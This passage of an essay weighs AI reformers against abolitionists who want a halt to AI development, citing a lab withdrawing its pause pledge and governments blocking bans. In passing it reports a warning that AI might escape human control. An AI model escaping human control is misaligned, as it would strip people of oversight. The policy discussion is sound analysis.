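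The calculation also leaves out the risk that a halt backfires. If one country stopped and others didn't, less careful developers could take the lead, as Karnofsky feared.

Whether a halt is the better remedy depends on why reform fell short. If reform failed because labs can rewrite their own promises, abolitionists have the better remedy, since a law would take that decision away from the labs. If it failed because governments are unwilling to constrain an industry they hope will put them ahead of rivals, a halt would be even harder to achieve, because they would have to impose much stricter limits. Both explanations fit part of the record. Anthropic withdrew its own pledge to pause, which fits the first. American officials silenced their own testers, and two governors blocked bans on releasing unreasonably risky models, which fits the second.

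Abolitionists can answer that governments' willingness to halt development may change suddenly. Hardly anyone in 2023 would have expected a British prime minister to warn Parliament that AI might escape human control, or a bill in Congress that would make building it punishable by prison. Reformers can say the same about governments' willingness to pass a licensing law, which would need fewer votes than a halt and no treaty with China.
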